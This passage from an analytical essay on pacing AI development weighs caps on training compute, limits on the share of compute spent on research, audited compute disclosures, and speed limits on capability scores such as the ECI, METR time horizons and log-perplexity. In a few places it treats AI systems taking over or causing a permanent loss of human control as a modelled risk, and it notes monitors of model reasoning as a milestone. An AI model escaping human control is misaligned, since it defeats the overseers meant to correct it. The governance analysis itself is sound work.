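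The natural fix is to limit effective compute instead. Nardo suggested something like this, the "effective training footprint", as a way to measure the target. If a major innovation cut the operations needed for a given test score by some factor, the footprint of every model trained with it would rise by the same factor.

This makes the target much stricter. If efficiency triples each year and effective compute may grow by only 58%, the permitted number of operations has to fall by 47% a year. With efficiency doubling every fourteen months the annual cut is 12%, and with efficiency doubling every five months it is 70%. So two governments could both announce the 0.2 OOM target while each year one let training runs grow by more than half and the other cut them by nearly half. The footprint also counts only major innovations, so a long series of small improvements could produce the same gain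 without being counted.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using broad capability tests to estimate the efficiency gain. For example, if last year's best method needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and this year's needs 4 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.5, and a regulator could lower a cap of 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵. They want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

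The adjustment would always come late, since a regulator learns of a better method only after somebody has used it. If efficiency triples every year and a conference meets annually, as in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the cap would allow three times the intended effective compute by the day before each meeting. Companies would also have a reason to hide their best methods from the regulator, because every improvement they revealed would lower the cap for everyone.

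A falling cap also gradually erodes the advantage of regulating compute, which is that large training runs are easy to detect. If efficiency tripled each year, a regulator who started with a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to lower it to 10²⁴ in a little over four years to hold effective compute constant. Inspectors would then be looking for runs that need 880 old chips instead of 88,000. MIRI's draft avoids some of this problem by restricting the research itself, but the regulator then has to police ideas and small experiments, which are far harder to count than operations.

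Because of the same problem, Erben and colleagues advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability over time. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise a threshold over time. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, smaller companies can reach it, and models of that size may turn out to be fairly harmless. Raising the threshold is sensible for a rule that triggers paperwork, but in a rule meant to limit pace, it would add to the growth that better methods already provide.

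### What the count leaves out

Pretraining used to account for nearly all of the compute used to make a model. Fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large models that Heim and Koessler knew of, so they recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining. But they also report that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Under a cap that counted only pretraining, a run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore yield a model as good as one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

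Counting the later stages of training helps, and California and New York both do this. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, would count all computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters, unless a specific exception applies. They warn that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. But a broader count only partly solves the problem, because a small amount of well-chosen training can still make a model much more capable.

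Training compute does not include inference. Newer models can spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and this often improves their results. A company can therefore get more out of a model without adding to its training compute. The extra computing costs money on every question, which limits how many people can use it. That offers some reassurance about widespread misuse but very little about the company's own use, since it might be well worth paying for a few thousand copies to work on the next model.

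Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also weaken limits on training compute. Under the EU's rules, the smaller model's total needn't include the compute used to train the stronger one. A distilled model could therefore fall below the reporting threshold despite owing much of its ability to a model far above it. A universal cap would be less vulnerable to this, because the stronger model would also have to stay under the cap. But if any country stayed outside the agreement, developers elsewhere could distill its models.

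A cap on training compute also has to define what counts toward a single run. EU rules require a company that merges several models to add up the operations behind each of them. A company that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. But it may leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, and failed or exploratory experiments. A company close to a cap could publish its synthetic data to exclude the compute used to generate it, though its rivals could then use the data too. Excluding experiments matters most, because final training runs are only part of what companies spend on research.

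Even the definition of an operation can cause problems. Miotti and Wasil's treaty specifies arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, but companies now do most of their training with shorter numbers, which chips can process faster. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the operations in a modern training run. The EU counts all operations equally, regardless of the length of the numbers.

Disputes like these matter much more for a limit on pace than for a threshold that triggers duties. Heim and Koessler say the exact counting method isn't critical for a threshold, since the largest runs grow about fourfold each year and a model just below the threshold will soon have a successor above it. The EU accepts estimates within 30%, because developers may struggle to give precise figures, for example before training is complete. But under a limit of 0.2 OOM a year, a company that went 30% over would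 gain nearly seven months of permitted growth, so a limit on pace would need more precise accounting than any law now requires.

### A filter or a speed limit

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, questioned in a 2024 paper whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and argued that fixed thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, because some large models are harmless, some small ones are dangerous, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. But they think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and closer tests should then determine what the developer has to do.

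This is a sound defence of existing law, since later tests will correct a filter's mistakes. It doesn't apply to a cap, which has no second stage to correct them. Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to circumvent, because with a given design and training method, less compute means a weaker model. They treat better algorithms as gradual technical progress, not as circumvention. That distinction is reasonable for a filter, but better algorithms make a cap lose its effect whether or not they count as circumvention.

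The strongest safety argument for limiting the growth of training runs is that larger runs may produce new abilities suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But the paper argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If abilities can appear suddenly as runs get larger, it is safer to grow by 58% and test the result than to grow fourfold, because each new model stays closer to one that people already understand. A growth limit would enforce those smaller steps, though a new training method could still produce a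 large jump in ability between two runs of the same size.

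## Limits on the share of compute spent on AI research

A cap on the size of each training run does not restrict the small experiments researchers run to look for better methods. By one estimate, the runs that produce finished models use only about a tenth of a company's research compute. The rest goes to experiments, data generation and the AI systems that help with research.

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and spends 10 on its final training run and 90 on experiments. If a regulator halves the permitted size of the final run, the company can move the 5 units it saves into experiments, so the search for better methods gets slightly more compute. If the regulator halves research compute instead, the company has 50 units for experiments and the final run together. A limit on research compute therefore slows the growth in algorithmic efficiency that makes a cap on training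 runs less effective over time.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that limiting the share of compute spent on AI research makes pacing much more effective than only postponing training runs does. Postponement lets companies store up better methods and gives rivals time to steal them.

Most proposals express the limit as a share of a company's total compute. Like a cap on training runs, this limit affects when companies first build more capable systems, though it also leaves them more chips for serving customers.

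### Counting a company's compute

Enforcing a limit on the share requires knowing what each chip was doing. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean set out a four-step procedure for finding this out, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company first logs every job its chips run, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). For a research job, the log records who owns it, which code and data it uses, which AI agent, if any, started it, and what further jobs it launched. For a job that serves customers, the log records the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results feed into training.

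The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and classifies the jobs using a mixture of AI classifiers and human reviewers. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The category includes experiments, data generation, training, and any AI agents that assist with these. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the boundary precisely, but they think this matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from jobs outside the category.

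The company then publishes, perhaps every two weeks, the overall split, the method behind it, any unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Larsen and Dean would start by putting these disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. They want to move them as soon as possible to financial filings or a new regulation, where a false statement would carry heavier penalties.

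Finally, an outside auditor verifies the figures. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see follows the claimed split and that the company has no other computing hidden from it. He thinks nearly every other rule on pace needs the same checks, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with a company before and after it moves compute out of capabilities work.

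| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% consists of 64% for research itself and 2% for customer use that feeds back into training.

These numbers are invented, but the few real ones available look similar. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate compute, and says the company will bring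 in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the first results, which is that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute during a week in July.

The financial accounts can't replace a log, because they measure dollars. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. An outsider therefore can't convert its spending into a share of working chips.

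### Caps, minimums and taxes

Once the split is known, a regulator can cap the share that goes to capabilities work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by about a year. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

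In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested limiting capabilities research indirectly, by setting minimum shares of compute for the uses it wanted to protect. For example, at least 70% would go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research that companies would have to publish, leaving no more than 5% for capabilities.

A minimum share of compute for customers constrains a company more than a cap on the share for AI research does. Under a 15% cap on research, the company can use the other 85% for anything else or leave it idle. Under a 70% minimum for customers, it needs enough customers to fill that share. If it doesn't have them, it must cut its prices or shrink its research further.

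The safety minimum raises a harder problem, since an auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and many projects are both. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research done with their safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would do all the work and then have to give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. However, a company might keep its best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research without much capability progress.

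Serving customers can also help a company's research, because the company could train on the conversations or pay an outside firm to generate training data. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree to do neither. Larsen and Dean would permit training on customer use but count that use as capabilities work.

Any of these limits could apply from the start or only after a trigger. The Institute for Progress prefers a trigger. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set the threshold at which they do. Companies that crossed the threshold would then have incentives to move resources from that research to wider use of AI or to safety work.

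felipecalerof would limit the absolute amount of research compute, using a cap together with a progressive tax, whose rate rises with the amount a company uses. Suppose the first 10 units are free of tax, the next 10 cost an extra 50% and any beyond that cost double, up to a hard limit of 30. A small laboratory would pay nothing. A large one would drop its least promising experiments first, because the tax is highest on its last few units. The hard limit would still hold if research became so valuable that companies were willing to pay any tax. But a progressive rate also gives a large company another reason to split itself into several small ones.

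### How much a smaller share slows research

Research needs people to think of ideas and compute to test them, so halving the compute doesn't halve the progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, puts this into a formula:

R ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

R is the speed of progress in AI research, L is research labour and C is research compute. If labour and compute both double, so does the speed. If only compute doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 37%.

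Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% leaves the company with 23% of its original research compute. With labour unchanged, its speed falls to 0.227^0.45, or about 51%, of what it was.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he finds any compute exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The company keeps 64% of its speed at 0.3 and 35% at 0.7. He also estimates that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research of this kind, and the rest from larger training runs. If training runs kept growing at their usual rate after the initial cut, overall progress would continue at about 68% of its former speed.

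Under the same formula, the limit slows a company less if safety research also advances capabilities. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that its 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly. A company that started at 66% would keep 31% of its speed with only the official 5%, but 43% with the extra 5%.

A cap on the share also has the weakness that research compute can keep growing as total compute grows, which a cap on the absolute amount would prevent. The table starts with 100 units of total compute and assumes that the total triples every year while labour stays fixed. Speeds are relative to the speed just before the cap.

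| Time since the cap began | Total compute | Research compute at 66% | Research compute at 15% | Speed without the cap | Speed with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 66 | 15 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 year | 300 | 198 | 45 | 164% | 84% |
| 16 months | 440 | 290 | 66 | 195% | 100% |
| 2 years | 900 | 594 | 135 | 269% | 138% |

After 16 months the company has as much research compute as before the cap, and from then on it has more. It still always works at about half the speed it could otherwise have reached. Its research compute follows the path it would have taken without the cap, but 16 months late, so in this simple model the cap can't delay any development by more than 16 months, however long it lasts. A milestone two years away would slip by about 11 months, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The real speed at 16 months might be somewhat lower than the table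 shows, because Greenblatt's formula doesn't account for the possibility that new ideas get harder to find.

The result depends on how fast compute grows. If compute quadrupled each year, research compute would recover in 13 months. If it only doubled, recovery would take 26 months. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold, but the amount of compute can grow at a different rate from spending when chip prices change. Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build.

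If total compute tripled each year, a regulator would have to lower the share from 15% to 5% after one year and to 1.7% after two to keep research compute constant. An absolute cap like felipecalerof's keeps it constant without adjustment. With a cap of 15 units, the company in the table would stay at 51% of its original speed, provided its labour didn't change, and could still buy as many chips as it liked for its customers. Under a 15% share cap, buying chips for customers would also raise the company's research limit, by 15 units for every 100 it added.

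Compliance with an absolute cap is harder to measure, though. If a company uses the same mix of chips for everything, an error in converting its compute to H100-hours doesn't change the share it spends on AI research, but under an absolute cap the company gains or loses by the full amount of the error. An absolute cap also requires a separate limit for each company, and the large ones would presumably ask for more.

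The AI Futures Project also objects that a constant share causes most of its delay while AI systems are still relatively weak. The project would rather have the extra time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the systems can do more to help with safety research. A regulator could begin with a loose cap and tighten it, but would need a way to recognise when that later stage had arrived.

### When AI does the research

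The discussion so far has treated labour as fixed, as if people did all of it. AI systems now do a growing part of the work, and they run on chips too. Larsen and Dean count the work AI systems do as capabilities work, so their cap would restrict it along with experiments.

In the extreme case, AI systems do all the research and the amount of labour is proportional to the compute that runs them. A cut from 66% to 15% then reduces both terms in Greenblatt's formula to 23% of their previous values. Because the exponents add up to one, the speed of research also falls to 23%, compared with 51% when people do the work. If AI systems supplied half of labour's contribution, the speed would fall to about 34%. The same cap would slow research more as companies automated more of it, which is when most supporters of pacing want a limit to have the greatest effect.

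The 23% is probably too low. With less compute, a company would run fewer copies of its model, each working as fast as before. Greenblatt argues that more workers are much less useful than faster ones, so losing some of them should slow research less than the formula implies. As models improve, the same chips also provide more or better labour. If research compute stayed at 23% of its old level, labour would have to become about 3.4 times as productive to restore the original speed. That was a long way off when Greenblatt wrote. He guessed that AI's effect on productivity at Anthropic was equivalent to making staff work about 1.55 times as fast, although the company had reported a fourfold gain. Delaying the use of new models for research would directly address the gains from better models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps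 about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

The best evidence on how far AI already speeds up research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed about 15 people and reviewed employee surveys, data on staffing and training compute, and results for released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

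*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. The team found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

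The estimate of a doubling is quite uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble the rest of research. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

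Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80%. Ruling out training compute as the cause doesn't rule out research compute, most of which goes to experiments. If AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas, their company has good reason to buy twice as much compute to test them. In Greenblatt's formula, the doubled labour raises the speed by a factor of 1.46 and the doubled compute by a factor of 1.37, which multiply to 2. Labour therefore gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%, which splits the 80% into about 44% for AI labour and 36% for research compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, and that the case for restricting research compute is correspondingly stronger.

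This is an inference about what Anthropic had reason to do, so it's weaker than a measurement of how much research compute it added. The inference is strongest if extra compute is easy to get at a steady price, but Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and that in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at prices well above its long-term rates. Such prices would discourage a company from matching every gain in labour with an equal gain in compute, although Anthropic clearly thought some extra compute was worth the money.

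In a sense, both estimates could be right. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from the extra compute. But a regulator needs to know what would have happened if the company couldn't have bought it. On Tadepalli's assumptions, doubling labour with research compute frozen would have raised the speed by 46% instead of 100%, so a cap on research compute would have prevented more than half of the acceleration without restricting how anyone used AI.

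### Who should give up the compute

Larsen and Dean would take compute from capabilities work and give most of it to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which group should provide the compute if a regulator wants more safety research, and whether customers should give up some of theirs.

His model follows one company from the full automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. The company runs a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control. The timing and the risk come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The regulator wants to lower the risk, subject to two limits. Customers may lose services worth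 no more than 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than a year late.

Moving chips to safety research helps it equally whether they come from customers or from capability research, but only taking them from capability research delays new capabilities. The delay gives safety research more time to produce results before each new capability arrives. But it also means that people spend more time living with each generation of dangerous systems, and it postpones the day when capability research is finished and its chips become available for other uses.

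The answer depends on how much that day is worth. In the baseline, if customers end up with more than 63.5% of all compute afterwards, they should provide the chips for safety now, because they would lose more from the delay. If they end up with less, capability research should contribute chips too. Customers would have 95% if they could use every chip that research released, so they should provide the chips. If the research chips were unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share would stay at 45%, and research should contribute as well.

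If the compute for safety work is taken from serving customers, and most of that work is done early, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Early safety work helps most because it reduces the danger at every later stage. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

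This argument against slowing research at all depends on how compute is initially divided. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes the better source of compute even when customers could use every chip it released, because a cut to such a large share causes relatively little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went to things other than paying customers, which suggests that the company is past that point. Capability research is also the better source if society is willing to let customers lose 34.5% of their services, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

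The model has one regulated company and represents competitors only through a one-year limit on delay. Its risks are assumed, so the fall from 75% to 51% depends on safety research working as well as assumed. The comparison between the two sources of compute is more useful than either percentage. It implies that capping only the capabilities share would miss part of the benefit, since the company could use all the freed chips to serve customers and none for safety research.

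### Errors and gaming

Companies could relabel their research or split into several firms, as felipecalerof expects. They could also use other organizations' compute, which would be plentiful. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. A rule would at least have to cover compute that companies rent or receive from others.

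Larsen and Dean argue that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would create strong pressure to evade it. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% under that pressure with additional measures. The AI Futures Project would also interview employees and protect whistleblowers, and thinks these two steps might be enough on their own if the penalties were harsh.

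Whether 6% is accurate enough depends on how tight the limit is. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour fixed, its research would run about 16% faster than the regulator intended. The AI Futures Project's minimums leave only 5% for capabilities. Under that cap, the same error would let the company use more than twice the permitted research compute and run its research about 43% faster than intended. The error would matter even more if the regulator lowered the share each year to offset the growth of total compute, because the permitted share would be 1.7% by the second year, well within the margin of error.

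Even with perfect accounting of compute, a company could obey the limit and still compensate for having less compute by hiring more researchers, choosing its experiments more carefully, or working on ideas that it can test on small models.

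## Speed limits on measured capability

Measuring what a finished model can do captures gains from better experiments and methods, whatever resources went into the model. A regulator could therefore limit how fast a capability score may rise and let companies decide how to stay within the limit. This idea has become more attractive as compute has become a poorer guide to capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California and New York begin to regulate only above that figure.

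A limit on capability scores is meant to control when more capable systems first exist, and how tightly it does so depends heavily on which measure the regulator chooses.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test works for every model. A test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given most models of 2023 a score near zero, and on an easier one today's models would all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calls its aggregate measure of language model capability, gets around this with a statistical method that psychologists use to compare people who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then finds the values that best reproduce all the known results, using this formula:

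expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If the slope is 0.1, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models 10, 20 and 40 points above that difficulty should score 73%, 88% and 98%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if a chain of shared tests connects them.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. Zero on the scale has no meaning, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Whether a rise from 160 to 170 is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140 depends on the method's assumptions. The formula also flattens near the top, so a benchmark does little to distinguish models that score 98% on it, and Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks to compare them.

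Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year over the previous two years. According to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, five points above the previous high. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later.

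These scores aren't very precise. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, is 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval is about as wide as six months of progress, though some of the errors would cancel if a company's old and new models were scored on the same tests.

A growth limit also has to specify whose score it applies to. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and attributed the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. If a limit applied to the best score in the industry, whichever company trained first could use up the year's allowance. If it applied to each company's own previous score, the law would protect the leading company's position, since no other company could grow fast enough to catch up.

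### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures capability in a more familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself may take a few minutes or all day.

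The ECI combines many kinds of test, while the time horizon comes mainly from software tasks and grows exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The obvious growth limit, a maximum number of doublings a year, would vary in strictness because equal multiples aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, so the same limit would constrain progress less over the first range than over the second.

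The time horizon suits a growth limit better than a ceiling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

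Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure as models improve, as METR itself warns. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on much longer tasks and on some that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that forecasters extrapolate from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation may explain part of the gap, as may the difference between tidy test tasks and real ones. But a regulator who limited the time horizon would mainly limit progress on work that a computer can check.

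### Log-perplexity from first principles

Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, doesn't involve tasks at all, only the prediction of text.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token in the text. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

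L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.07. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.9, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.9 equally likely tokens. If the model had given every correct token a probability of 1, the log-perplexity would have been zero.

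Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, because a good predictor only has to store what it fails to predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large dataset. He thinks that most of AI's intelligence comes from this process, and that the many other techniques mainly harness it.

A model can have lower log-perplexity than another and still be wrong more often, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. A cautious model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets nine right with a log-perplexity of 0.55. A confident model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two. It gets only eight right,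 but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.22.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 0.90. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. A fall from 0.90 to that range would reduce a model's average uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally likely options to 2.

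He also expects current methods of checking models to become less effective as this happens. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge each other's arguments that they are safe, before anyone first uses them. He then proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow the first.

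Each common "speed limit" is a conditional gate, so a company that met the milestone early wouldn't have to slow down. Pachocki gives no figure for the first limit, and his 0.68 to 0.70 window is a forecast of where new abilities will appear.

He acknowledges four weaknesses. Log-perplexity is hard to compare across companies, it isn't tied to tests that would tell a company what to do, it misses progress made after pretraining, and its floor is unknown. The floor exists because programmers make some choices at random, so no model can predict text perfectly. A fall from 0.75 to 0.70 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.65, but only a fifth if it is 0.50. A regulator that permitted a fall of 0.05 a year therefore wouldn't know how much of the avoidable error it was allowing companies to remove.

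A limit on log-perplexity has a large advantage over a compute limit because it also covers progress from using compute more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes a METR employee who thinks a log-perplexity limit is much better because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

### How fast was 2026?

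METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old pace and about fifteen months at the new one.

Progress over the same year looks much less dramatic on the ECI. The score rose 20 points, from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later, compared with a trend of 14 points a year.

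| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model from any company | 14 points a year | 20 points in the year to November 2026 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | Pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Log-perplexity, OpenAI's models | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year since February 2026 | 7.1 |

A law that held progress in 2026 to its earlier pace would have required companies to cut the year's gain by 30% if it measured progress by the ECI. If it used log-perplexity instead, OpenAI would have had to cut its rate by 86%.

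Part of the difference may come from the data. In later updates, METR puts the acceleration between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's loss, perhaps because OpenAI's had been unusually flat beforehand. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible.

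In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then succeeded around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, the sevenfold figure mostly reflects one company working through a backlog, and wouldn't last. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that METR should have ruled it out before turning to more dramatic explanations.

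METR's researchers suggest that the ECI shows no matching break because models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning to solve problems, and improvements in this can raise benchmark scores while log-perplexity barely changes. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress would have come mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from better prediction in 2026, with the ECI rising fairly steadily throughout. The hypothesis fits the history of OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.2 had about the same log-perplexity as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older and far less capable.

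### Tokens and bytes

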